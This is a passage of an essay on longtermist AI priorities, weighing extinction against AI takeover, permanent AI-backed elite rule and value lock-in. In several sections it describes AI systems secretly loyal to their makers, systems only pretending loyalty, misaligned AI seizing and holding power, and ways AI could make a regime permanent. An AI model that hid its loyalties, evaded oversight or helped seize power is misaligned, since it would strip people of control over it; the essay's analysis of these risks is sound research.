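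The comparison weakens a case that rests on extinction alone. A 1% chance of losing everything has the same expected loss as a 50% chance of losing 2%. If MacAskill is right about the probabilities, the events in his larger category would match extinction in expected loss even if they made the future only slightly worse on average. But the probabilities are his own judgment, given in a discussion without a calculation. Another participant thought human extinction was the most likely result of disempowerment, whereas MacAskill put the chance that the human species would continue past 2100 at above 50% and perhaps above 80%.

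The other judgment comes from *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, a July 2026 guest essay for 80,000 Hours by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. He argues that moral errors will probably reduce the future's expected value more than extinction will. Nearly every past society committed atrocities that it failed to recognise, he says, so it would be suspicious if such atrocities had stopped thirty years ago. He adds that they do more damage as people become more powerful.

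His main present-day example is factory farming. He worries more about the suffering of wild animals, because most people would be glad to be rid of factory farms but want to preserve nature as it is. He also fears that people will build digital minds in huge numbers and treat them badly. He thinks better advice might not help, because people who already believe they should give up meat or donate more money mostly don't.

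The historical argument is good evidence that future societies will make serious moral mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how much value those mistakes would lose compared with the best feasible future, and Bentham's Bulldog gives no figures. He presents the comparison with extinction as his own view. His warning about digital minds could persuade people with many moral outlooks. But his claim that a civilisation might lose most of its achievable value by failing to create as many happy lives as possible depends on the contested premise that adding happy people is good.

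## Testing whether an outcome would be permanent

On the accounting that most defenders of the broad case use, a terrible regime that eventually ends destroys very little of the future's value. Suppose that civilisation would otherwise last a million years, all about equally good, and that a dictatorship destroys all the value in one century. The loss is one part in 10,000, so a 10% chance of that dictatorship has the same expected loss as a 0.001% chance of extinction. The dictatorship would be horrible, like Bostrom's ten-year Reich, but on this accounting it would be comparable to extinction only if it lasted.

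Whether a harm is permanent can reverse a decision. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical case in which terrorists could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons, and a strong world government would cut the chance of this happening this century from 1% to zero. The government would also be more authoritarian, which would lower the value of civilisation by 5% at all future times. Creating it would be a mistake, because keeping 95% of the future's value for certain is worse than a 99% chance of keeping all of it. But if the damage faded after a thousand years, it would remove only 0.005% of the value of a million-year future, and the world government would be worth creating.

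Lasting that long is much harder than outlasting any past regime. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year survives for a century on average, but its chance of surviving for a thousand years is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.004\%$$

If AI made the regime a hundred times more stable, it would have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years and practically no chance of lasting a million. For it to have even odds of lasting a million years, its chance of collapse would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million per year. So an argument that AI would make a dictatorship permanent has to show that the causes of collapse would disappear almost completely, not just that AI would help dictators hold on to power.

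### The wash-out objection

The effects of human actions tend to fade, often within years and nearly always within centuries. According to the wash-out objection, nobody today can predictably change what life will be like in the very distant future by influencing who rules or which values win. Extinction looks like the clear exception, since nobody would be left to undo it. A longtermist who accepts the objection can agree that elite rule would be horrible and still conclude that preventing extinction matters far more.

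MacAskill replies in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of Forethought's Better Futures essays. He counts an effect against the objection only if history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be. A dictator's national anthem, for example, might survive for a billion years without making the future any better or worse, so it would not meet the third condition.

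Extinction meets these requirements less easily than it seems to. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, human extinction leaves the region empty only about a quarter of the time. If the replacements were as good as humans, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than a simple calculation suggests. These are guesses, though Grilo's estimate for successor species points the same way. Preventing extinction can also have no lasting effect if humanity dies of something else a few decades later.

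AI takeover is a bigger problem for anyone who uses the objection against the broad case. Calling takeover a long-term loss depends on judging that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, which nobody can do if comparing distant civilisations is hopeless. Anyone who does make that judgment needs a reason not to ask whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

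One possible reason is that all human-run futures might resemble one another much more than any of them resembles a future run by AI systems. MacAskill answers that human-run futures would still differ enormously in value, so the dispute again depends on how fussy the right moral view is. A reader who thinks that most futures with happy people are about equally good can fear AI takeover and care much less about which humans end up in charge.

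### Why earlier regimes ended

The evidence that effects fade over time comes from a world where every ruler died and every army consisted of people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the main causes of past instability. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

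| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | How AI might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Nazi Germany planned a thousand-year Reich and lost the Second World War after 12 years | One power dominates the world, or defence becomes so easy that nobody can invade |
| Ageing and succession | A dictator dies and the next leader has different views | Rulers stop ageing, or leave control to AI systems that share their goals |
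| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Little remains to invent, or the ruler gets every invention first |
| Rebellion | An army stages a coup, or declines to stop one | AI soldiers and police never change sides |

The best-known of these is the death of dictators, and the evidence on it is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if ageing ended.

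Both could be right, since a dictator who doesn't die of old age will probably lose power some other way. Suppose each of the four causes in the table has a 1% chance of ending a regime in any year. The average regime then lasts about 25 years. Removing one cause extends that to 33 years, and removing three extends it to a century. Only removing all four makes the regime permanent, so even a convincing argument that AI would remove just one cause supports only the conclusion that a dictatorship would last longer.

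### AI systems that enforce a constitution

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might deal with all four at once. It would write down the rules it wants to last, train an AGI to understand and enforce them, and make every military and police machine obey that AGI. It would also keep copies of the AGI in many places. If a new kind of dispute came up, or it suspected that the working AI systems had changed, it would start up an original copy and consult it. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the US Constitution instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it.

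The best-supported part of the case for permanence is data storage. Computers can protect data by keeping several copies and using the version most of them agree on. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given position, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%, and adding more copies reduces it exponentially. An earthquake could destroy a building full of computers, but not copies on other continents. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would add up to a 63% chance over a million years. Finnveden and colleagues think a civilisation of AI systems would be far sturdier than a human one, because its main danger from an asteroid or a supervolcano would be dust blocking the sun, and it could run on nuclear power.

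The plan also requires AI systems that reliably share the ruler's goals, which nobody yet knows how to build. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant power would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. Its systems need only match humans, and it can ban rival systems, so it can use slow and expensive ways of checking its own. They think people could probably solve this version with enough time and money. If not, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, rather than human politics continuing as usual.

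Whether a ruler could watch everyone depends on the price of computing. In 2022, $10 an hour could rent about as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. At that price, assigning one AI system to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's economic output. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a thousandfold fall, the same surveillance would cost about $0.7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need to watch everyone so closely. It might be enough to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, or from escaping into space to found one.

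They are most confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and invention altogether. If no aliens interfere, they think a society could more likely than not stay stable for a trillion years, and they would still give this at least a 20% chance on a cautious reading of their own argument. They are arguing about what would be feasible, and they say little about whether anyone would want to keep a society stable for that long.

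It does suggest why rulers might seek lasting stability. AI could make society rich enough to afford stability easily, and could speed up events so much that rulers would need far more stability than they do now just to be safe for the rest of their natural lives. MacAskill adds that rulers who expected to live indefinitely would have selfish reasons to preserve a regime that mortal rulers might allow to end.

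### Locking in values without a dictator

Value lock-in can happen without anyone seizing power. If people can choose the preferences of the AI systems they build, and perhaps eventually of their children, each generation can make sure the next one agrees with it. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality advances the same way, designing our successors could end moral progress even in a democracy.

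People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become so certain that no evidence would shake their faith, and communities might pressure their members to make themselves incapable of holding views that almost everyone finds repugnant.

These cases explain why Finnveden and colleagues avoid Ord's definition of lock-in, which requires that important features of civilisation become almost impossible to change. Beings designed to be content with their society may be able to change it but never will. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in as a moment after which there is much less uncertainty about some important feature of the future. As they point out, one disadvantage of this definition is that it covers both a rash decision to fix today's opinions forever and a society that has thought for centuries and is still open to argument but unlikely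 to change its mind.

Space settlement could make the distribution of power permanent even if everyone's values kept changing. MacAskill calculates that sending small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's energy output. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. If a settled star system is easy to defend, whoever claims it first can keep it indefinitely. Allocating star systems first come, first served would then favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and auctioning them would favour whoever was richest.

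A mediocre future is most likely to become permanent without anyone planning it if star systems turn out to be easy to defend. The idea is close to pure conjecture, because no one knows whether they will be, and history gives reason for doubt. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found better weapons.

### From an AI lead to permanent elite rule

An AI-backed elite would have to gain power before it could make its rule permanent. Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume a dominant institution without explaining how one would arise, but 80,000 Hours describes several ways a small group might take control. Combining these with the mechanisms above gives five steps to permanent elite rule, each of which could fail.

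1. A company or government gets far ahead in AI. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement may speed up the next, so a lead of a few months could become very large. But progress might soon slow down and let rivals catch up, or competition might put equally capable systems in many hands.
2. The leading group stops needing other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. A group with enough capable AI systems would not have to persuade that many people to go along with its plans. This step could take a long time. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that AI could do every task by 2047, but that all human occupations would be automatable only by 2116.
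3. The group takes over a powerful institution, such as a national government. An official might control military AI trained to obey him and not the law. A company might build AI systems that are secretly loyal to its leaders and that pass this loyalty on to later systems. An attacker might hack an army's machines. Audits for hidden loyalties, strict security inside AI companies, and military AI that refuses illegal orders would make all this harder.
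4. It extends its control from one institution to the world. 80,000 Hours concedes that this could be a long way to go, since no country has more than a quarter of the world's income and no company has even 1%. Other governments could keep up, form an alliance, or deter the leader with weapons it can't stop.
5. It makes its rule permanent by removing the causes of collapse in the table above. The rulers might fall out with one another, lose control of their AI systems, or choose to give up power.

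The historical evidence is mainly relevant to the third step. Coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, partly because they require so many people to cooperate. But a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. AI could make such a small force much more effective.

The probability of the whole sequence depends heavily on the estimate for each step. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, elite rule becomes permanent about 3% of the time. If each has an 80% chance, the figure is 33%. 80,000 Hours worries that some steps make others easier, as when a group uses its wealth to gain political influence and uses that influence to shape what people know. A strong reason for hope is that most powerful people would lose if someone else succeeded, so they have an interest in preventing it.

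At the fifth step, MacAskill is less hopeful than one might expect that a ruler will have a change of heart. He argues that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that a dictator never has to listen to a good argument against his views.

The third step is also risky for the plotters. A group that seizes a country with AI systems in place of people has to trust those systems, and has few people left to check them. If the systems are only pretending to be loyal, the group will have brought about an AI takeover and lost power itself. This risk makes elite rule less likely to last, but only because an AI takeover could replace it.

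### How a lock-in could fail

A regime doesn't need all the technology for permanence at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is very likely to last 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, uses those to secure 40 more, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carries a 10% risk of collapse, the regime needs 17 periods to pass a million years, and its chance of getting through them all is

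$$0.9^{17} \approx 17\%$$

That is a high chance for such a long time. If the risk is 50% per period, the chance falls to about 1 in 130,000. Nobody has evidence about which figure is closer to the truth, or whether regimes can keep doubling their security.

AI systems may not keep the goals they started with. They have to keep learning to enforce anything in a changing world, and if their values are mixed up with their other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning may change those values. Goals also depend on concepts, so a rule can come to mean something its makers never intended, even if every system applies it faithfully. For example, an AI system instructed to protect "citizens" will need to decide whether digital copies of people count.

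Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies for this problem. The regime could keep resetting its AI systems to their original state, have less-informed copies supervise those that have learned more, or brief many copies differently and compare their answers. But the original copies need to learn about the new situation before they can judge it, and then it may be unclear whether they have been corrupted or have reasonably changed their minds. As a last resort, the regime could forbid philosophy, or all progress. That would protect its values, but if it stopped technological progress before it could leave Earth, the sun would destroy it in a few billion years.

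Chance could also end a regime's lock-in. AI systems that sometimes try things at random in order to learn might start a change that nobody can reverse. If this has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, it will probably happen within a million years. The regime could reduce this risk by having three systems make each decision separately and following the majority. If each system errs independently in one decision in a thousand, at least two will err on the same decision about three times in a million. But systems with the same design and training are likely to make the same mistakes, so the true figure could be much higher.

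Finnveden and colleagues use a similar argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, then over enough time it will enter one. Both arguments are valid, and which one matters depends on whether the chance of leaving such a state ever falls close to zero. A society that escapes one lock-in may enter another, possibly a worse one.

New technology has often disrupted the rule of the powerful, and AI could produce a century's worth of inventions in a few years. Someone trying to rule permanently would face the most disruption at the start, before they had the means to prevent it. Finnveden and colleagues think that a ruler who already controls most of the world's AI systems could survive almost any single invention. Their main doubt is about cyberattacks, because a flaw shared by every machine could bring down a centralised world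 but would only damage a divided one.

### The same test for AI takeover

The case for AI takeover risk also depends on the outcome being permanent, and people who make the narrow case rarely defend that claim separately. Carlsmith's 40% estimate for permanent disempowerment covers both AI gaining control and keeping it, so a reader can't tell how likely he thought humans were to regain control.

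The arguments that a takeover would last are mostly the same. AI systems don't age, they can copy themselves, and they wouldn't depend on human soldiers or workers. They also wouldn't need to be loyal to any person, as they would under elite rule. But they would still have to keep their own goals stable as they learned, give the same goals to whatever systems they built next, and avoid fighting among themselves. We have no more experience to help us judge whether they could do this than we have for immortal dictators.

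| Outcome | Best support for its lasting | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | History: extinct species don't come back | Whether another species or aliens would take humanity's place |
| AI takeover with survivors | Theory: digital minds can copy themselves without errors | Whether the AI systems would keep their goals and stay united |
| Elite rule | History: losing human supporters has brought down many regimes, and AI could replace them | Whether AI systems would stay loyal, and whether one group could control the world |
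| Value lock-in | Theory: AI systems could store detailed values and judge new cases by them | Whether people would choose to fix their values, and whether further thought would undo the choice |
| Mediocre future | Physics: reaching other star systems takes little of the sun's energy | Whether early claims would hold, and whether later people would be unable or unwilling to do better |

The theory deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. Mathematics shows that a computer can preserve a set of instructions almost perfectly, but not that the systems following them will keep power. Holden Karnofsky helped to popularise the idea that this century might settle the very long-term future. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, he conceded that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and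 Lock-in* later made the argument in much more detail, but its strongest conclusions are about what a dominant power could do if it tried.

MacAskill goes further and estimates how much will be settled this century. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) to fall by about a third, mostly because of events other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation, and most of the future could remain open even if he is right.

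A forecaster can show the uncertainty about permanence by estimating the chance of it separately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 15% chance that a worldwide AI-backed elite takes power, and a 20% chance that its rule is permanent if it does. The chance of permanent elite rule is then 3%, and only that part belongs in a forecast of existential catastrophe. Even the 3% should be reduced to allow for the chance that such rule would waste less of the future than the definition requires. The other 12% is the chance of a tyranny that ends. The forecaster should split the estimate for AI takeover in the same way, even if permanence turns out to be much more likely there.

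## Dividing effort between misalignment and other AI risks

Defenders of the broad case also complain that the narrow case draws money and careers to misalignment and away from elite rule and value lock-in. There is decent evidence that the effort is lopsided, less evidence that this is a mistake, and very little evidence about what caused it.

### How uneven the effort is

80,000 Hours counts a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power. As of September 2025, it knew of only one public round of grants on the subject, worth $4 million, though it says more was available privately.

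In May 2026, MacAskill guessed that AI safety gets 10 to 100 times as much quality-adjusted money and labour from the effective altruism and AI safety communities as work on extreme concentration of human power does. He gave the figure, without a calculation, in a comment on Hutchinson's (2026) essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*

The ratio depends on which work is counted under each risk. Much AI safety work, such as checking AI systems for hidden objectives, also makes it harder for a person to use those systems to seize power. Governments, courts, academics and civil society already do a great deal to limit ordinary concentrations of power, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Including all of that would shrink the gap and might reverse it, but very little of that work concerns a state that no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers.

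A lopsided split can still be the right one. Suppose that each doubling of the effort on a problem removes the same fraction of the risk, so that a newcomer to a field of 1,000 people achieves a tenth of what they would in a field of 100. Effort should then be divided in proportion to the size of the problems. Someone who thinks AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and permanent elite rule a 3% chance, and that the two would be equally bad, should want about three times as much effort on takeover. To defend a ratio of 30 to one, they would also have to believe that each doubling removes a tenth as large a fraction of the risk from elite rule, which is a claim about tractability, not about definitions.

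It is harder to say whether the narrow case caused the imbalance. Some of the shortage is deliberate, since 80,000 Hours advises most people against working directly on concentrated power for now. The field is also young, and people may avoid it because they don't know what work to do.

### Why longtermists changed their minds

If the narrow case does keep people focused on extinction and takeover, it does so less than it used to. Hutchinson thinks that a decade ago longtermists very often focused on events that would kill everyone, and that they now worry much more about outcomes like extreme power concentration. The change confused her because she had seen little written in its defence. One commenter replied with a list of earlier posts that question the focus on extinction. Another, Tobias Häberli, thought the change had happened in the past two years, after a period of unusual focus on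 extinction, and that people had talked more about positive visions for the long term a decade ago. If he is right, the change is partly a return to an older view.

Hutchinson gives three developments that could justify dividing effort between misalignment and other AI risks. The first concerns misalignment. Ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI systems would be unable to understand human goals at all, but they can now work out what someone wants from a brief, vague request. When their goals differ from ours, those goals are often easy to understand, as when a system cheats to finish a task. More people also work on misalignment now, so each additional person may add less.

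The speed of AI progress matters too. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to take control of it. If progress took many decades, governments could adapt. At a continuous and fairly fast pace, some people have time to see that controlling superintelligence would be useful and plan for it, but governments don't have time to respond. She adds that US politics looked worse than she would have expected at this stage, with a federal government unusually opposed to AI safety legislation and less respectful of the separation of powers.

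These reasons differ in strength. The evidence about misalignment concerns systems much weaker than the ones people fear, and new evidence about how AI systems behave could quickly reverse it. The current evidence is also a reason to worry more about elite rule, because an aspiring ruler needs AI systems that understand and follow instructions.

Opinion might also have shifted for reasons that don't justify the shift. Hutchinson thinks that upheavals such as the turnover of OpenAI's board made people more aware that some important people seem intent on amassing power, even if an informed observer would have expected that all along. A more divided United States makes protecting democracy feel urgent. Longtermists also now work in a larger coalition, and many of its members find concentrated power more believable than extinction, which gives longtermists a perhaps unconscious incentive to emphasize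 concentrated power. She worries that she is partly deferring to the mood around her.

She now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but doubts that elite rule is comparable in importance to AI takeover. Her doubt comes mostly from the wash-out objection, under which extinction stands out because nobody could undo it. She also treats misaligned AI as the most likely cause of extinction, but MacAskill disputes that takeover would usually kill everyone. He says present civilisation uses only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so some humans could survive if even a tiny fraction of AI systems cared very slightly about keeping them, perhaps out of nostalgia, to honour a promise or to run experiments on them. If he is right, the irreversibility of extinction is a much stronger reason to prioritise work on engineered pandemics than work on misalignment.

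### A small survey and a large argument

The survey evidence for a change in priorities is slight. MacAskill asked people at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026 to rank nine areas by where they would place a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. The combined ranking put AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI arrives, and biological catastrophe came fifth. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh and the governance of space ninth.

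MacAskill attaches "massive caveats" to the results. Only 16 people answered, and they probably differed from those who didn't. The question also concerns one additional person, so someone who thinks misalignment is a much bigger but crowded problem could rank concentrated power first.

A year earlier, from 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum held a public debate on a related question. Users marked on a scale how far they agreed that, on the margin, it was better to work on reducing the chance of "our extinction" than on increasing "the value of futures where we survive". In *Discussion Thread*, the organiser, Tremlett (2025), defined the margin as the best place for the next talented person or funder with no preference of their own. "Our" meant all intelligent life originating on Earth.

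The result of the vote is nearly impossible to use as evidence about misalignment because of how the question defined "our". Under that definition, an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would count as survival, so preventing takeover counted as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore voted against prioritising extinction work, although he held that AI risk deserves the most attention. William Kiely thought the definition completely changed the meaning of the question, so he ignored it and voted fairly strongly for extinction work. The two may have agreed about what to do even though they voted on opposite sides.

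Tremlett suggested fixing this by counting a future with morally valuable digital minds as survival and a future run by AI systems without consciousness as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this builds a moral judgment into the question, and asked how to count an AI civilisation in which only a small part had moral value. The vote tally is therefore less informative than the reasons people gave. Many who favoured extinction work thought it more tractable, including Buck, who called improving good futures "probably higher importance, but much less tractable". Several voters on the other side doubted that the future would be worth saving without changes, for instance because people might treat digital minds as they now treat livestock.

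### When preventing extinction makes things worse

The debate question assumes that the two aims compete. They do in an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, where a world government removes a 1% risk of extinction but permanently lowers the value of the future by 5%. Anyone who considers only extinction will prefer that government, but it reduces expected value from 0.99 to 0.95 of what a future free of both harms would be worth. In general, such a government is worth creating only if the extinction risk it removes is greater than the fraction of the future's value it sacrifices. If the extinction risk were 10%, the same government would be worth creating, because it would raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.95.

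The example stipulates a 5% loss, which in practice would be a guess made by people who disagree about politics. But if the loss is equally likely to be 0.5% or 10%, the average is 5.25% and the government is still a mistake. People who leave the loss out because they can't measure it in effect assume it is zero, and this is the most concrete way the narrow case can bias a decision.

### Measures that serve both aims and measures that don't

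Unlike the world government, most of the measures under discussion help with more than one risk. Hutchinson notes that whistleblower protection at AI companies helps to expose many of the largest risks, whoever or whatever causes them, and that pausing AI development would give people time to prepare for all of them. The measures 80,000 Hours recommends for countering concentrated power overlap heavily with work against misalignment.

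| Measure | AI takeover | Elite rule |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing AI systems for hidden objectives | Can expose a system pursuing its own goals | Can expose a system secretly loyal to its makers |
| Strict security inside AI companies | Makes it harder for a misaligned system to tamper with its successors | Makes it harder for insiders to plant a loyalty |
| Transparency about what AI systems can do and who uses them | Outsiders can spot dangerous systems | Outsiders can spot a group pulling far ahead |
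| Whistleblower protection | Staff can report ignored safety warnings | Staff can report a conspiracy |
| Pausing AI development | Gives researchers time | Gives lawmakers time |
| Putting advanced AI development in a single project | Removes the race that tempts developers to skimp on safety | Hands one group the most powerful technology |
| Sharing the best AI systems widely | Helps more people defend themselves, but can spread dangerous capabilities | Stops any group getting far ahead |
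| More government control of AI companies | Can force companies to take care | Hinders a company's power grab and helps an official's |

Leaving elite rule out of the case for AI risk does less damage to the measures in the first five rows than defenders of the broad case suggest, because the narrow case already supports those measures. The omission can still affect how people design them. An audit that checks only whether a system does what its developer intended would pass a system that the developer had deliberately made loyal to himself. A whistleblower law limited to technical safety might not protect an engineer who reports an order to plant such a loyalty. These gaps are easy to fix once somebody has thought of them.

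The two dangers also make each other more likely. A person trying to seize power with AI would want systems that can hide their loyalty from auditors, would rush them into government and the army, and might follow an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it. A misaligned system could exploit all of that, perhaps by offering to help an ambitious person. A commenter on Hutchinson's essay similarly argues that a dictator might hand more control to AI systems to stay in power. So even someone who doesn't care which people rule has a reason to support work against elite rule, because it can reduce the risk of AI takeover.

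The aims conflict most clearly over whether to centralise AI development. 80,000 Hours concedes that a sole developer would have no rivals pushing it to cut corners, and that centralisation might also make great-power war and the misuse of bioweapons less likely. But it argues that other measures can manage those risks, and that the struggle to become the sole developer could make powerful people more reckless. It thinks the overall effect of centralisation on other AI risks is unclear.

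Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to 7% and raise the chance of permanent elite rule from 5% to 12%. Let $b$ be how bad elite rule is as a fraction of how bad takeover is. The project is worth having if

$$7 + 12b < 10 + 5b$$

which means that $b$ must be below about 0.43. Someone who makes the narrow case sets $b$ at zero and approves the project. Someone who thinks the outcomes about equally bad rejects it. The argument over centralisation therefore depends on a comparison that the narrow case leaves out.

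### Whether human takeover would be worse

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note first released in January 2025, compares a world seized by AI systems with one seized by a single person or small group using AI. Davidson tentatively leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares the character of AI systems with that of humans. He finds present systems kinder and more patient than most humans, and expects future ones to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness they can get away with, while developers reward AI systems for being helpful, harmless and honest. Developers can also watch the systems' behaviour, and even their reasoning, far more closely than society can watch a person.

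But the people or AI systems that would take over the world are not a random sample. We know roughly how much people vary, while the values of future AI systems could turn out to be almost anything, and a wider spread makes the worst cases worse. For example, suppose moral character is scored so that higher is better, and that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below −2 would seize power, the humans who would do so average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6, even though AI systems have better character on average.

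Davidson then qualifies this picture, because whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect other people's rights and accept correction. Training might give an AI system good values but fail to make it accept human control, so a takeover would be strong evidence of disobedience and only moderate evidence of bad values. He expects humans who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and more prone than AI systems to sadism and revenge, though they might behave better once their position was secure. He also thinks they would blunder more, for instance in handling threats, unless they followed AI advice.

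Davidson concedes that extrapolating from today's training is too optimistic. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward finishing the work, with only a little training in kindness. A system with a strong drive to keep projects on schedule might use the future for something almost worthless to people. Davidson still expects such systems to create a good deal of value by human standards.

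LessWrong replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* criticised this extrapolation more than anything else in the essay. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely a takeover is and how bad the victor's values would be. Another pointed out that AI systems often learn something other than what their trainers wanted, as when a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers in the images. He saw no reason to expect unintended goals to be ones people would recognise, though he admitted that this was an intuition about complex systems.

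The same commenter argued that AI takeover is more likely than human takeover to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants extinction and most of what people want involves other people. A sceptic answered that past conquerors spared others because they needed them. A dictator without that need might replace most of humanity with AI companions more attractive and amusing than people, or keep survivors so powerless that the difference from extinction would hardly matter. The reply was that a world with people in it can still recover.

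One commenter noticed that readers were taking "might be worse" to mean "will be worse in expectation", and said the essay's own arguments left him thinking that human takeover would be somewhat better than AI takeover, with a lot of uncertainty. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence. But human takeover only has to be roughly as bad as AI takeover to affect how effort should be divided, because a $b$ of 0.6 is already well above the threshold in the centralisation example.

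Another reply is that alignment research makes a difference in worlds where people narrowly solve the problem but would otherwise have narrowly failed. An AI system that is nearly aligned may keep some human values, so the gain from success may be smaller than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. The gain shrinks further if success can lead to elite rule. If a fifth of the worlds saved from AI takeover ended up under an elite rule as bad as the takeover, alignment research would lose a fifth of its value. Most of the reason to do it would remain, but work on who controls the aligned systems would look considerably more valuable.

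### Whether more effort would help

The most common reply in the March 2025 debate was that people may have little power to change non-takeover outcomes, even if those outcomes matter a great deal. Several voters made a version of the wash-out objection and doubted that anyone could tell which other interventions would do lasting good. On MacAskill's figures, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight points of Surviving, so these critics must think that Surviving is more than eight times as easy to increase, and many would readily agree that it is.

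Their case is strong against projects aimed at mediocre futures. A post on the page for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* notes that people kept asking what anyone could do to make the future better if humanity survives. It lists some activities that might do this without making survival much more likely, but acknowledges that it leaves the matter abstract. The case is weaker against work on elite rule, because the table above lists several measures that a company or legislature could adopt now. 80,000 Hours says that so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows how tractable the problem is. The structural forces could be too strong to overcome, especially if one developer gains an enormous lead.

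The number of people already working on a problem also affects its tractability. Derek Shiller argued in the Tremlett thread that everyone has reason to fear extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user objected that environmentalists, libertarians and every other political movement are trying to bring about a better future for humanity. Shiller answered that nearly all of them assume the world will work as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are thinking about a future in which AGI is common.

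Some efforts to reduce AI risks might do harm. On concentrated power, 80,000 Hours warns that publicising how a small group could take over may give somebody the idea, or persuade rivals to grab power first because they expect others to. It can also rally the people who stand to gain. The organisation suggests less confrontational language, preferring "power concentration" to "power grabs", and favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency rules, over detailed accounts of how a coup might go.

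Warnings about misalignment can backfire too. Hutchinson recalls that the early public messages of OpenAI and DeepMind were heavily about keeping the world safe, so concern about dangerous AI was part of how two leading developers explained why they were building it. The risk of backfiring is a good reason to choose methods carefully in both fields, but it does little to justify counting only one of them.

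Critics also say that people can agree to avoid a catastrophe much more easily than they can agree on a good future. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, asked, as a sample question, whether any way of improving the future has moral support as broad as preventing extinction does, and said in the discussion thread that he hadn't seen one. He was uneasy about shaping the future beyond making sure it exists, since visions he would have found unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. He acknowledged that this view might be self-defeating, and another user argued that if each generation's values look bad to the next, it is unclear why the future is worth saving.

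One can reply, without settling that question, that preventing permanent rule by a few keeps later generations free to reject today's ideas, and that Tremlett's worry is a reason to protect that freedom. Such rule is hard to prevent, according to 80,000 Hours, because the few who expect to win are already powerful and can hide what they are doing, block new rules, and remove old ones that become inconvenient.

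## Presenting the case to the public and to governments

Critics of the broad case predict that people who would have accepted the danger of AI takeover will stop listening if they are also warned about elite rule or comfortable but mediocre futures. This assumes that extinction and takeover are the believable part of the case, and the response to the best-known public warning gives some reason to doubt that.

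### The 2023 statement and its critics

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They declared that reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", as it should be to reduce the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. Many critics objected that the statement named extinction and no other outcome of AI, which suggests that naming only extinction does not protect a speaker's credibility.

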